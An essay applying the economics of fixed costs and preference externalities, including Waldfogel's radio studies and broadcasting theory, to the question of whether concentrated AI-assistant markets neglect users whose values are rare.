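# Will markets for AI assistants neglect users whose values are rare?

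## The question and the ideas it rests on

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that answers questions and does tasks that people describe in ordinary language. A few companies supply most of the assistants in use, and each designs its product for hundreds of millions of people. Some of those people hold values that few others share. Economists have long argued about whether markets serve such buyers.

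Milton Friedman's *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) makes the case for optimism by comparing buying with voting. A vote produces one outcome, and the losing side has to live with it. In a market each man can vote "for the color of tie he wants and get it". Friedman allowed that people must decide together on indivisible things such as national defence, because two citizens cannot have different amounts of it. But people no longer have to agree on matters they can settle by buying, so the market eases the strain on a divided society by "rendering conformity unnecessary". He thought distrusted minorities had the most to gain, because someone buying bread does not know or care who grew the wheat.

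Joel Waldfogel replied in *Preference Externalities* (1999) that this is true of only some products. His example is a person in Fargo, North Dakota, who wants Afghan food. A restaurant has costs to meet before it serves its first meal, so it will open only if enough other people in Fargo want Afghan food too. He concluded that in such markets, much as in elections, a person does better when more people share her tastes. The person in Fargo can go without even if nobody there dislikes Afghans, so the protection from hostility that Friedman valued doesn't help her.

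Friedman himself came close to the same point. In explaining how unpopular ideas get into print under capitalism, he wrote that a publisher must expect a market "large enough to yield a satisfactory return". He thought this was good for unpopular writers, since a publisher who cares about returns will print opinions he dislikes. But it also means that a writer whose opinions interest only forty people won't be published.

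Waldfogel later turned the argument into a book, *The Tyranny of the Market*, which other economists criticized. Klein (2007), in *Waldfogel's "Tyranny of the Market"*, objected that a sale that never happens is not coercion, whereas taxpayers are compelled to pay for things they do not want. This objection affects what to call the outcome and what a government may do about it, but not the prediction about Fargo. Klein's other objection matters more here. He argued that costs are not fixed and that sellers have every incentive to lower them. Satellite and internet radio had already gathered scattered listeners into audiences worth serving. Waldfogel had named both technologies in 1999 as likely to help, so he and Klein disagree less on this point than the rhetoric suggests. Waldfogel also granted that it may be efficient for small groups to have fewer options, because an extra variety can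 cost more than it is worth to the people who want it. "Neglect" therefore means that a group is left with fewer or worse-fitting products, and leaves open whether anyone should correct this.

### Costs, minorities and externalities

A *fixed cost* is a cost of creating a product that does not depend on how many people use it. A theatre company pays for the same set, cast and rehearsals whether five people come or five hundred. That is why you might find Samuel Beckett on stage tonight in New York but not in Topeka, Kansas, an example from *The Tyranny of the Market* (2007), Marginal Revolution's review of Waldfogel's book. *Marginal cost* is the cost of serving one more user. For a restaurant, it is roughly the cost of the ingredients for one more plate.

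A *preference minority* is a group that is small in its market and has different tastes or values from most users. Lovers of Afghan food are a preference minority in Fargo, though presumably not in Kabul. A *preference externality* is the effect that the number of other consumers with particular tastes has on the products available to you. Each lover of Afghan food who moves to Fargo makes an Afghan restaurant slightly more likely to open there, which unintentionally benefits the others.

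The effect can also be harmful. Suppose the Afghan restaurant exists and barely breaks even. A Persian restaurant opens, and a third of the Afghan restaurant's customers switch because they like it slightly better. The Afghan restaurant closes, and the people who wanted only Afghan food lose it. Waldfogel compared this to the tyranny of the majority, but noted that the group whose choices cause the harm need not be a majority.

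Sellers respond to tastes in two ways. They can launch a new product, which economists call *entry*, when they expect revenue to cover the fixed cost. They can also change an existing product's *positioning*, meaning which tastes it suits best, as when a cook makes every dish milder because most diners ask for that.

### How values get into an assistant

A user who believes it is wrong to kill insects might ask an assistant what to do about ants in the kitchen. The assistant's answer depends on decisions at several stages.

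The developer first trains a general model, called the *base model*, to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. This is the first and most expensive stage of training, and the model picks up values from the writing. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) notes that this kind of training pushes a model towards the patterns of speech of the people who produced the text. If most of what people write about ants concerns getting rid of them, the model is likely to continue a passage about ants by mentioning poisoned bait.

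Developers then give the base model its manner, values and refusals through further training, called *post-training*. In a common method, people compare possible answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Sorensen and colleagues observe that this method implicitly fits the model to an average preference and treats disagreement among people as noise. If one rater would never poison an ant and most others would, the method treats that rater's preference as a small error.

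The *provider*, the firm or body that offers the assistant to users, then writes system instructions, a text that precedes every conversation and is normally hidden from the user. A provider can use it to set a tone, rule out topics or tell the assistant to ask before assuming. The user's own instructions and the assistant's memory, a store of facts from earlier conversations, come last. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes assistants that can identify the account they are serving from anonymous ones that behave identically towards everybody. It classes *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, as anonymous. That is right for the model as released, though a person with the skill and the hardware can retrain it afterwards.

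An assistant's *default behaviour* is how it acts when the user has given no instructions or history. *Personalisation* is adapting that behaviour to one user through instructions, memory or further training. *Steerability* is how faithfully an assistant takes on values or a viewpoint when someone asks it to. An assistant can serve a user well in one of these respects and badly in another. Our user may get advice about bait by default, write one sentence in her settings, and from then on get advice about sealing cracks. In that case the market has put her to little trouble. It has put her to much more if the assistant keeps drifting back to bait, or suggests sealing the cracks but adds a paragraph on why insects probably do not suffer.

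### Three meanings of pluralism

*Pluralistic alignment* is researchers' term for the attempt to make AI serve people with differing values, not only an average person. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three meanings of the term, which treat rare values very differently.

*Overton pluralism* takes its name from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a public regards as acceptable at a given time. A model has this property if it gives all the reasonable answers to a question instead of picking one. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it or if significant swaths of the population would agree with it. Evidence seldom settles questions of value, so whether an answer to one counts as reasonable depends mostly on the second test, which a rare value can fail simply because few people hold it. They also point out that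 somebody has to decide where the window ends, and that a badly drawn window produces false balance.

*Steerable pluralism* requires a model, given a query *x* and an attribute *a* (such as a value, a school of thought or a culture), to produce a response that faithfully reflects *a*. This definition applies regardless of how many people hold *a*. However, someone has to decide which attributes to allow, and broad labels risk stereotyping. For example, an assistant told that a user is Buddhist may give textbook Buddhist answers that don't match the user's own views.

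*Distributional pluralism* requires a model to be as likely to give a particular answer to any prompt as a member of a chosen reference group would be. This is useful for simulating a survey, but almost useless on its own for serving a preference minority. If one person in a hundred thinks it is wrong to kill ants, a perfectly calibrated model gives that person's answer one time in a hundred, regardless of who is asking.

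Steerability comes closest to what a user with rare values needs from an assistant, but it leaves a large gap because it helps only people who know they can ask and can put their values into words.

### Who supplies assistants now

Many people now use AI assistants. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that about two thirds of British adults use them. Alphabet's chief executive said in October that the Gemini app had reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in September.

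Three companies account for nearly all of the measured traffic. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), which uses estimates from the analytics firm Similarweb, gives these shares of web visits to seven large assistants in October 2026:

| Assistant | Company | Worldwide | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | 56.6% | 62.9% |
| Gemini | Google | 24.7% | 16.5% |
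| Claude | Anthropic | 11.7% | 14.8% |
| Four others together | DeepSeek, xAI, Perplexity, Microsoft | 6.9% | 5.8% |

Estimates of market share vary a lot with the method. Counts of web visits leave out people who use an app. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports that when the firm Graphite added app sessions, ChatGPT had more than 81% of the total across six services in September, and no rival reached 10%. Using a different count, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) put its share under half in June. Momentic also leaves out Meta AI, which is built into Meta's other apps, and Chinese assistants such as Doubao and Qwen. Website visits also don't include the use of open-weight models that people run on their own machines.

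The market leader can also change. ChatGPT had 76.5% of these web visits in February 2025, and Claude had 1.4%. But a rival helps only the users who try it, and most people have not tried many assistants. Salience, a marketing agency, cites Similarweb figures of 494 million users for ChatGPT, 310 million for Gemini and 86 million for Claude, with only 29 million using all three.

A concentrated market could still serve users whose values are rare. Unlike three restaurants with fixed menus, three assistants that adapt to each user could in principle offer millions of varieties. How many they actually offer depends on costs and incentives.

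### When the argument from media would carry over

Waldfogel named two basic conditions for his result, large fixed costs and preferences that differ sharply between groups. Two more are implicit in his account and in the theory he took from the economist Michael Spence. For assistants, the four conditions are these:

1. Each additional variety has a substantial fixed cost.
2. Users' preferences differ sharply.
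3. Sellers cannot charge each user what the product is worth to that user.
4. The number of like-minded users is limited.

The relevant fixed cost is the cost of creating each new variety of assistant. A base model may be hugely expensive, but if it can support any number of varieties, its cost is no obstacle to adding another. Whether adding one takes a paragraph of instructions or a new round of training is an empirical question, and probably the most important one in the comparison.

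Users' preferences over assistants differ sharply on some topics and hardly at all on others. A user who will not kill ants wants the same help with a spreadsheet as everyone else, but she disagrees with most people about pests, food and perhaps medical research. She therefore loses less when the market neglects her values than a listener who dislikes everything on the radio. She also has less reason to leave a good general assistant for a worse one that shares her views.

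Pricing matters because a product can be worth more to users than it costs to make and still lose money. Suppose a variety has a fixed cost of $100 and no marginal cost, and ten people want it. Five would pay $15 and five would pay $8, so it is worth $115 to them. At a single price of $15 the seller takes $75, and at $8 the seller takes $80. Neither covers the cost, so the variety is not launched. A seller who could charge each person their maximum would launch it. Assistants mostly look like the single-price case, because developers publish list prices and many people use a free version. Advertising is also spreading in ChatGPT, according to The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*. This further weakens the link between revenue and value to users, since an advertiser pays for a user's attention regardless of how much the user values the answer.

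Assistants differ most obviously from restaurants in how many like-minded users they can reach. If one person in ten thousand holds a value, about fifteen people hold it in a metropolitan area of 150,000, and about a hundred thousand hold it among an assistant's billion users. A hundred thousand people are enough to support many products, if the provider can find them and the fixed cost is modest. Even a worldwide market may be small for rarer values, or for combinations that only a handful of people hold.

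### Rare values, rare languages and small groups

Most of the evidence on whom AI serves poorly concerns speakers of less common languages or members of demographic groups. Speaking a particular language or belonging to a demographic group is not the same as having rare values, and the differences affect what the evidence can prove.

A speaker of Faroese may have ordinary opinions, but little Faroese text exists to train on. This is a problem for the base model, which is the most expensive stage of training. By contrast, English has plenty of writing on non-violence towards animals, and the English-speaking user who spares ants can state her view in a line. Findings about languages will therefore tend to overstate how hard it is to accommodate values like hers, at least when people have written about those values.

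Demographic groups are a convenient stand-in for people with shared preferences because surveys record them. Collina and colleagues test their theory with demographic groups in the role of users. Waldfogel similarly used race, Hispanic status and age, with good reason, since he could show that the groups listened to different stations. Demographic groups are a weaker stand-in for people with shared values. People who refuse to kill insects include Jains, some Buddhists and some secular philosophers, but no census counts them as one group. An assistant could match the average opinion of every age group, race and religion in a survey and still fail the people in each group who disagree with that average. It could also fail them by wrongly guessing their values from their backgrounds.

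## How fixed costs decide which tastes are served

Suppose someone wants to publish a magazine about keeping a house free of insects without killing any. The fixed cost, for writers, editors and a designer, is $50,000 a year. Each subscriber pays $30 a year, and printing and posting their copies costs $5. That leaves $25 per subscriber towards the fixed cost, so the magazine breaks even at 2,000 subscribers.

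The general rule is the *entry condition*. A new product can survive if

*n* × (*r* − *c*) ≥ *F*

where *n* is the number of users, *r* is the revenue per user, *c* is the marginal cost and *F* is the fixed cost. The smallest group that can support a product is therefore *F* / (*r* − *c*). For the magazine, this number changes a lot with the publisher's plans:

| Plan | Fixed cost | Revenue per reader | Marginal cost | Readers needed |
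|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | $50,000 | $30 | $5 | 2,000 |
| One person writes it at home | $5,000 | $30 | $5 | 200 |
| Readers will pay more | $50,000 | $55 | $5 | 1,000 |
| Free copies, paid for by advertising | $50,000 | $6 | $5 | 50,000 |

Cutting the fixed cost to a tenth cuts the number of readers needed to a tenth. Revenue has a less regular effect, because only the margin over marginal cost helps cover the fixed cost. If serving each reader costs $5, advertising worth $6 a reader leaves a margin of $1, and advertising worth $5 leaves none, so no number of readers would be enough. Radio stations avoid this problem because an extra listener costs them nothing, but providers of AI assistants face it because every answer uses some computing power.

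*n* counts actual users, not everyone who might like the product. If only one in ten people who spare insects would subscribe, the original plan needs 20,000 such people. Rivals raise the number further by splitting the audience. Economists therefore usually state the condition for a whole market, in which sellers keep entering until one more would lose money. For radio, Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2014), in *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities*, require that each existing station of a given type earn at least its fixed cost, and that each would earn less than that if another station of the same type entered.

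### How other people's tastes help or hurt

Whether newcomers to a market help you depends on what they like and what they will settle for. Waldfogel illustrates this with a market for apples and bananas, where a seller needs 10 buyers to cover the fixed cost. Apple stalwarts buy only apples, and banana stalwarts buy only bananas. Flexible buyers prefer bananas but will buy apples if there are no bananas.

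If everyone is an apple stalwart, newcomers can only help. With nine apple stalwarts, there are too few customers to support a seller, so nobody gets apples. A tenth makes one seller viable, and a twentieth makes room for a second, which also helps if people value having a choice of sellers.

If the market has both kinds of stalwart and no flexible buyers, the two groups have no effect on each other. Ten apple stalwarts get one apple seller whether they live among twenty banana stalwarts or none. So a larger market helps a preference minority only if it has more people who share the minority's tastes.

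Flexible buyers, like the diners who left the Afghan restaurant for the Persian one, make harm possible. Suppose there are five apple stalwarts and five flexible buyers. An apple seller gets ten customers and survives, but a banana seller would get only five. Then five banana stalwarts arrive. A banana seller would now get ten customers, so one opens, and the flexible buyers switch. The apple seller is left with five customers and closes, so the apple stalwarts have no seller, although there are as many of them as before.

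| Apple stalwarts | Flexible buyers | Banana stalwarts | Buyers a seller needs | Apple sellers | Banana sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 10 |

Waldfogel's point is about who gains and who loses from the change. He doesn't claim that it is bad overall, and ten people now eat their favourite fruit, whereas only five did before.

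The apple stalwarts were vulnerable because their seller depended on customers who preferred something else. Ten stalwarts could have supported a seller by themselves, and five could do so if the threshold fell to 5 buyers, which would bring apples back. Waldfogel lowers the threshold from 10 buyers to 1, and the same fifteen people then support five apple sellers and ten banana sellers.

This only works if it becomes cheaper to sell apples. If only bananas become cheaper to supply, the flexible buyers may leave even sooner. Wildman and Owen describe a similar case in *Program Competition, Diversity, and Multichannel Bundling in the New Video Industry*. Some viewers want a programme whose audience is too small for advertisers to support, so they watch another broadcast programme instead. Video cassettes then let a company sell them their favourite directly. The broadcast programme loses part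 of its audience and gets worse or goes off the air. The people who liked it best may lose at least as much as the cassette buyers gain. When they wrote, Wildman and Owen knew of no type of programme that had disappeared this way, though some major boxing matches had moved to pay television.

### When rivals copy the popular programme

Economists worked out much of this theory for broadcasting. Anderson and Waldfogel (2015) point out in *Preference Externalities in Media Markets* that media industries typically combine high fixed costs with differing tastes. Broadcasters also faced a limit on the number of channels, which in 1952 led the economist Peter Steiner to a surprising argument for monopoly.

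*The media and advertising* (Anderson and Gabszewicz, 2005) illustrates Steiner's argument with a population in which 67% will watch only game shows and 33% only sports. If two competing companies run one channel each, both show game shows, because half of the larger audience is 33.5% of the population and sports would bring in 33%. If a monopolist owns both channels, a second game show would only take viewers from the first, so the monopolist shows sports on the other channel and everybody has something to watch.

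More channels weaken this argument. A third competitor would choose sports, because splitting the game-show audience three ways would give each channel only 22%. A smaller minority needs more channels before it is served. If 8% of people want sports and 92% want game shows, the first eleven channels all show game shows and the twelfth shows sports. According to Wildman and Owen, with enough channels, competing broadcasters supply every type of programme whose audience can cover its cost, though they go on duplicating the popular ones. At that point fixed costs, rather than a shortage of channels, keep a taste off the air.

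Steiner also assumed that people watch their favourite type of programme or nothing. Beebe's *Institutional Structure and Program Choices in Television Markets* (1977) gave counterexamples involving a programme that is few people's favourite but everybody will watch if nothing better is on. Suppose 60% of viewers prefer sports and 40% prefer drama, but all of them would watch a game show rather than switch off. A monopolist can show one game show, reach the whole population and leave the second channel empty. Two competitors would not both show it, because each would have half the audience and either could get 60% by switching to sports. The other would then have only the drama lovers, and would lose nothing by showing them drama.

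This disagreement matters for AI assistants because a single provider can offer many varieties, as Steiner's monopolist could. Accommodating users with rare values brings the provider extra revenue if they would otherwise go without an assistant or choose a rival's, but not if they would put up with the standard version. So for a seller that already has customers, *n* in the entry condition counts only the people whom the new variety would win or keep.

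Both models leave out competition through advertising, because they take the revenue from each viewer as fixed and assume that advertisements never drive anybody away. *Market Provision of Broadcasting* (Anderson and Coate, 1999) lets broadcasters choose how many advertisements to carry, and lets viewers dislike them. Two identical game shows would then compete by cutting advertisements until neither earned anything, so broadcasters would avoid exact copies. Steiner's case for monopoly also weakens, because if advertisements bother viewers very little, a monopolist in the paper's basic model can show plenty of them to everyone on one channel, and has no reason to pay for a second programme where two rivals would have supplied both.

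Duplication returns in their model once programmes of the same type differ a little, as two country music stations do. It is no longer pure waste, though, because some country fans prefer the second station. Suppose there are 600 country fans and 200 people who want only talk radio. Each listener values their ideal station at $4 and the least suitable station of the right type at $2. If there are two stations and advertisements cause little annoyance, both play country, because each then gets 300 listeners, while a talk station would get only 200. Replacing one country station with a talk station would cost the country fans $300 in total, or 50 cents each on average, and would give the talk listeners $600. On these numbers, the broadcasters would duplicate country whenever the talk audience was less than half the size of the country audience, and this would be a mistake if the talk audience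 was more than a sixth of that size.

### Products worth more than they earn

Users usually value a product at more than they pay for it. Economists call the difference *consumer surplus*. If you would have paid $15 for something priced at $8, your surplus is $7. Dixit and Stiglitz state in *Monopolistic Competition and Optimum Product Diversity* the principle that a product is worth producing if its revenue and consumer surplus together cover its cost. Sellers consider only revenue when deciding whether to enter a market, so some products that meet this test never appear.

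Markets can also err in the opposite direction, by offering too much variety. A new product may earn most of its revenue by taking customers from existing ones, which economists call *business stealing*. Mankiw and Whinston, in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, show that if an entrant causes its rivals to produce less, entry is worth more to the entrant than to society. Michael Spence had analysed both forces in 1976. Whether a market offers too much or too little variety depends on which is stronger, and Chen and Riordan note that models in this tradition allow either result.

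Both errors can occur in the same market, and they can fall on different groups. Berry and colleagues give an example with a preference majority of 1,000 people and a preference minority of 500. Each group uses only the products aimed at it. The first product for a group attracts a quarter of its members, the second brings in another eighth, the third another sixteenth, and so on. Each product has a fixed cost of 100 and no marginal cost, the price is 1, and products for the same group share its customers equally. Because the price is 1, the number of customers is also the revenue:

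| Products for the group | Majority customers, total | Per product | Minority customers, total | Per product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 250 | 125 | 125 |
| 2 | 375 | 188 | 188 | 94 |
| 3 | 438 | 146 | 219 | 73 |
| 4 | 469 | 117 | 234 | 59 |
| 5 | 484 | 97 | 242 | 48 |

The majority gets four products, because a fifth would bring each one's revenue below 100. The minority gets one. A planner who cared equally about every customer and could afford five products would also give the majority more, three to the minority's two, so the majority having more products doesn't by itself show bias.

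The market's bias toward the majority appears in the last product launched. The majority's fourth product costs 100 and earns 117, but only 31 of its customers are new. The other 86 come from the three existing products. A second product for the minority would also cost 100 and would bring in about 62 new customers, twice as many, but nobody launches it because it would earn only 94. A planner who deliberately chose the majority's product would have to value a majority member's consumption at least twice as much as a minority member's. Economists call these implied values *welfare weights*.

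Berry and colleagues show that the result holds fairly generally when each group uses only its own products and likes them equally well. When groups share products, the bias could be in either direction, so they estimated the weights from radio data.

If the fixed cost were 30 instead of 100, the majority would get sixteen products and the minority eight. The majority would still have twice as many, but nearly the same share of each group would find something they want. At a fixed cost of 100, 47% of the majority and 25% of the minority are customers. At 30, the figures are 50% and just under 50%, which is as high as they can go in this example. A difference in the number of products is therefore a poor measure of neglect when products are cheap to create.

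Dixit and Stiglitz found one case in which the market produces exactly the right amount of variety, at least if the government cannot cover firms' losses out of general taxation. In that case, buyers are equally willing to swap one variety for another however many varieties there are. This contradicted a common belief among economists that such markets produce too much variety. But the case assumes that all varieties cost the same and are equally popular, so it gives little reason to expect markets to serve preference minorities well.

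When Dixit and Stiglitz allowed products to differ, they found that markets are biased against products that a few people want intensely, and concluded that a market will favour football matches over opera. Suppose that staging either one costs $800. A hundred people would each pay up to $10 for the football match, and four people would pay up to $400, $300, $200 and $100 for the opera. Each event is worth $1,000 to its audience. But the football club can collect the full $1,000 by charging $10, while no single price for the opera brings in more than $600, so only the football match covers its costs and takes place.

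The opera's small audience is only part of the problem. If its four admirers would each pay $250, a single price would collect the full $1,000. Sellers have the most trouble with products whose few users differ widely in how much they value them. People with rare values could easily differ in this way. Someone who has built her life around sparing insects and someone who would mildly prefer to spare them might want the same assistant but pay very different amounts for it.

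### Advertising, subscriptions and charging people differently

When advertisers pay for a programme, viewers' enthusiasm barely affects its revenue. Anderson and Gabszewicz report that a 30-second commercial on American prime-time television cost about two cents for each household it reached. Twenty such commercials bring in 40 cents a household, so a drama that costs $100,000 needs 250,000 households to cover its cost, however much they like it. If only 50,000 devoted households watch, advertising brings in $20,000. But if each of them would pay $3 to watch, a subscription service could collect $150,000 and make the drama.

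In *Television Programming, Monopolistic Competition, and Welfare*, Spence and Owen (1977) compared television funded by advertising with television funded by subscriptions. According to Wildman and Owen's summary, competition for advertising revenue works against programmes that have small audiences, cost a lot or appeal strongly to a few people. Competition among subscription services often has the same biases, but they are much weaker because viewers who care more can pay more. With no limit on channels, competition among subscription services will probably give better results, though not always. A subscription monopolist tends to offer too little variety because a new programme takes customers from its existing ones.

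Anderson and Gabszewicz point out that advertisers pay more for viewers who are likely to change what they buy, and to buy a lot. A small group with money to spend and unsettled shopping habits may therefore be well served by a market funded by advertising, while a larger group of poor people may be badly served. How well such a market serves people with rare values will depend partly on what else they have in common.

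Anderson and Coate find that letting broadcasters charge viewers never reduces the number of programme types and sometimes increases it, which supports Spence and Owen. But the combined burden of fees and advertisements on viewers may rise, and some viewers stop watching even though serving them would have cost nothing.

The additional programme may also not be worth making. Suppose that 1,000 viewers are spread evenly between two types of programme, and that viewers at either extreme value the wrong type $2 less than the right one. When only one type is available, adding the other is worth $500 to viewers in total. Yet under subscription, each of two competing broadcasters can collect $1,000, because it has half the audience to itself and can charge for the better match. If the second programme costs $700, a broadcaster will launch it, and society will lose at least $200. But charging viewers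 gives the best possible result if they dislike advertisements more than advertisers value them and the second programme costs less than $500. Subscription services will then supply both types without advertisements.

None of these calculations separates how much people care from how much money they have. The legal scholar C. Edwin Baker observed in *Two Misplaced Objections* that the claim that markets give people what they want needs a caveat about what they can afford. Many people who go to see *Titanic* would fly to New York for an opera if money were no object. A pensioner who can spare $3 for something she loves counts for less than a banker who would pay $30 on a whim. Dixit and Stiglitz had the same reservation about opera, and thought its neglect could justify a subsidy provided that income was already distributed as it should be.

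The opera would go ahead if its seller could charge each person the most they were willing to pay, which economists call perfect *price discrimination*. But the seller would have to know each person's maximum, and the audience would keep no surplus.

Bundling products achieves some of this without such detailed knowledge. Suppose an opera channel and a sports channel each cost $10 to run. Anna would pay $9 for opera and $3 for sports, and Ben would pay $3 for opera and $9 for sports. Sold separately, neither channel can earn more than $9, so neither covers its cost. But Anna and Ben would each pay $12 for the pair, so a company that sells only the pair collects $24, which covers the $20 cost of both. This may be part of why cable companies sold packages of channels, though packages also saved them money.

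A subscription to an AI assistant is also a bundle, because one price covers help with spreadsheets, recipes and moral questions. Bundling could help pay for features that few people want. But unlike Anna, who would not have paid $12 for sports alone, many subscribers would pay the full price for help with spreadsheets alone.

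## Radio and television: how programming follows the size of each audience

American radio fits the theory unusually well. A station pays for staff, equipment and music rights, but one more listener costs it nothing. Its signal covers one area, and people want local news and weather, so each city is more or less a separate market. Cities also differ greatly in who lives in them, so economists can compare the programming available to black listeners in cities with many black listeners and in cities with few.

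Waldfogel made this comparison across 246 markets in 1997, with nearly 6,000 stations in total. The ratings firm Arbitron measured the *listening share*, which is the share of the population who tune in for at least five minutes during an average quarter-hour. The listening share averaged 15.8%, and Arbitron reported it separately for black listeners in 100 markets and for Hispanic listeners in 51. "White" in these figures means everyone who is not black.

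An industry directory sorted the stations into more than 40 formats, such as country, gospel and news. Waldfogel called a format black-targeted if more than half of its listeners nationwide were black. By the same test, Spanish-language radio was the only Hispanic-targeted format. The average market had 24.5 commercial stations, of which 1.9 were black-targeted and 1.1 Hispanic-targeted.

### Do more stations bring in more listeners?

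Larger markets offer more radio to listen to. After controlling for region, racial mix and the share of people who drive to work, an additional million people is associated with about two more stations, one more format and a listening share 0.2 percentage points higher.

But the additional stations may not be the cause of the additional listening. If people in one city happen to love radio, stations will open to serve them, and the city will have many stations and a lot of listening even if the newest stations attracted no new listeners. To get around this problem, Waldfogel used population as an *instrument*, meaning something that affects listening only through its effect on the number of stations. He predicted each market's number of stations from its population, then checked whether markets with more predicted stations had more listening. A local love of radio can't distort the prediction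 because the prediction is based on population.

By this method, each additional station raises the listening share by 0.10 points, twice the figure from a simple comparison. That is a little surprising, since the method should have removed an exaggeration and so produced a smaller figure. One possible reason is that big cities also encourage listening in other ways, such as through longer drives to work. Waldfogel allowed for how many people drive but not for how long.

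Either way, the effect is small, because most of a new station's audience comes from other stations, and most people whose favourite station closes find another they can put up with.

### How far tastes differed

Newcomers to a city help a listener only if they share that listener's tastes. To measure how much two groups' tastes differ, Waldfogel used an index that sociologists use to measure neighbourhood segregation. For each format, the index takes the difference between the percentages of listening that the two groups give to it, then adds up these differences and halves the total. If one group divides its listening 60–40 between country and jazz, and another divides it 10–90, the difference is 50 points for each format and the index is 50. Half of either group would have to change format for the two patterns to match.

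| Groups compared | Index |
|---|---|
| Teenagers and people over 65 | 75.7 |
| Black and white listeners | 72.2 |
| Hispanic and non-Hispanic listeners | 46.9 |
| Teenagers and people aged 18 to 24 | 31.2 |
| Men and women | 19.6 |

The comparisons by age and sex use 1993 data and a slightly different list of formats, so they are only roughly comparable with the others. The index for black and white listeners is not far below the 80.1 for housing in fifteen northern cities in 1980. Country music made up 12% of white listening and 1.5% of black listening. The seven black-targeted formats together made up 61% of black listening and about 3% of white listening.

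Some of these gaps would probably have been wider if everyone had had the same choice of stations, since black listeners in a city with no black-targeted station had to listen to something else. Radio World reports that Waldfogel still found a divide in a later study for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters. Stations with an "urban" format drew half of black listening and only 4% of listening by everyone else.

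### Who gains stations and who loses them

The main results concern what happens to the number of stations of each type when a market has more people from one group:

| An additional million | Stations aimed at that group | Stations aimed at everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| White people | +4.6 | −0.6 |
| Black people | +6.9 | −12.8 |
| Non-Hispanic people | +3.1 | −0.6 |
| Hispanic people | +5.6 | −2.6 |

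The average market had only about 80,000 black residents, so a million is a misleading unit. On these estimates, 100,000 more black residents would bring 0.7 more black-targeted stations and 1.3 fewer white-targeted ones. All the figures except the loss of 2.6 stations are statistically distinguishable from zero.

The first column shows the preference externality in its simplest form. The second is more striking, especially the loss of white-targeted stations, which Waldfogel explained in the same way as the closure of the apple seller in his fruit market. In the two markets with no black-targeted station, all black listeners used white-targeted ones and so helped to keep them in business. Other formats still drew 63% of black listening in the eight markets with one black-targeted station, and 37% in the 57 markets with four or more. So when a small black population grows, the first stations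 for it open and white-targeted stations lose part of their audience. White listeners have a much smaller effect on black-targeted stations, because every market had at least seven white-targeted stations and white listeners never had to settle for a black-targeted one.

Waldfogel repeated the analysis on the 60 markets with fewer than 750,000 people, where radio frequencies should be less scarce, and got much the same results. This counts against the simpler explanation that frequencies are limited and a new station for one group takes one that the other group's station would have used.

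The largest loss may still be an overestimate. The two figures for black residents imply that a market has about six fewer stations in total for each additional million black residents. Defection alone shouldn't reduce the total. When the newcomers arrived in the fruit market, a banana seller replaced an apple seller, and the total stayed the same. The margin of error on the loss of 12.8 stations is about 8 in either direction, so the true loss could be much smaller.

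Waldfogel later became more cautious about harm between groups. The 1999 working paper describes the effects across groups as small and possibly negative. In the version he published in 2003, which covers 247 markets, he calls them "much smaller" than the effects within groups and "nonmonotonic", meaning that they do not consistently rise or fall as a group grows. The finding that people benefit from others like themselves did not change. That finding is more robust, and it is the only one of the two that the neglect of preference minorities depends on.

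### Did people listen less?

A group with fewer stations may not mind if its members also like the stations aimed at other groups. Waldfogel therefore checked whether more people in a group listen to radio when more stations target them. Using population as an instrument again, he estimated that an additional black-targeted station raises the black listening share by 0.8 points, while an additional white-targeted station raises the white share by 0.15. Black listeners were apparently more likely than white listeners to turn the radio off if no station suited them.

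His conclusion that stations aimed at the other group make no difference is slightly too strong. By the same method, each white-targeted station raises black listening by 0.19 points, an effect just large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Black listeners may have benefited from white-targeted stations, though far less than from black-targeted ones.

He also compared listening directly with the size of each group. An additional million white residents raises white listening by 0.4 points and leaves black listening unchanged. An additional million black residents raises black listening by about 2.7 points, although this estimate is imprecise, and has no clear effect on white listening. So white listeners lost stations without listening noticeably less, and they still had more than twenty others in the average market.

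How much a group listens to radio is a poor guide to how well stations serve it. In an average quarter of an hour, 17.9% of Black people were listening, compared with 15.4% of white people, even though far fewer stations aimed at Black people. The same was true of Hispanic people. Similarly, a group's heavy use of AI assistants doesn't show that the assistants suit it.

### Spanish-language news and voting

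A shortage of news could matter more than a shortage of radio stations, because people use news to decide whether to vote. Oberholzer-Gee and Waldfogel (2008), in *Media Markets and Localism*, studied the spread of local television news in Spanish, which 14 American metropolitan areas had in 1994 and 25 had in 2002. A market needed about 350,000 Hispanic residents before it was more likely than not to have such news, and the number of other residents made no difference.

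Places that gain Spanish-language news may differ from other places in many ways, so Oberholzer-Gee and Waldfogel combined three comparisons of turnout: before and after the news arrived, between Hispanic citizens and everyone else, and between years with and without a presidential election. The last comparison guards against the possibility that Hispanic residents were becoming more interested in politics anyway. Growing interest should raise turnout in every election, whereas local news should matter less in a presidential year, when national media supply most of the coverage.

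The data came from about 230,000 responses to a government survey. In years without a presidential race, Hispanic turnout was 5.1 percentage points higher where Spanish-language local news was available, controlling for personal characteristics and the size of the Hispanic population. The turnout of other citizens did not change. In presidential years, Hispanic turnout did not increase significantly. *Media Markets and Localism* (Oberholzer-Gee and Waldfogel 2009), the version published a year later, put the gain at 5 to 10 points relative to non-Hispanic turnout.

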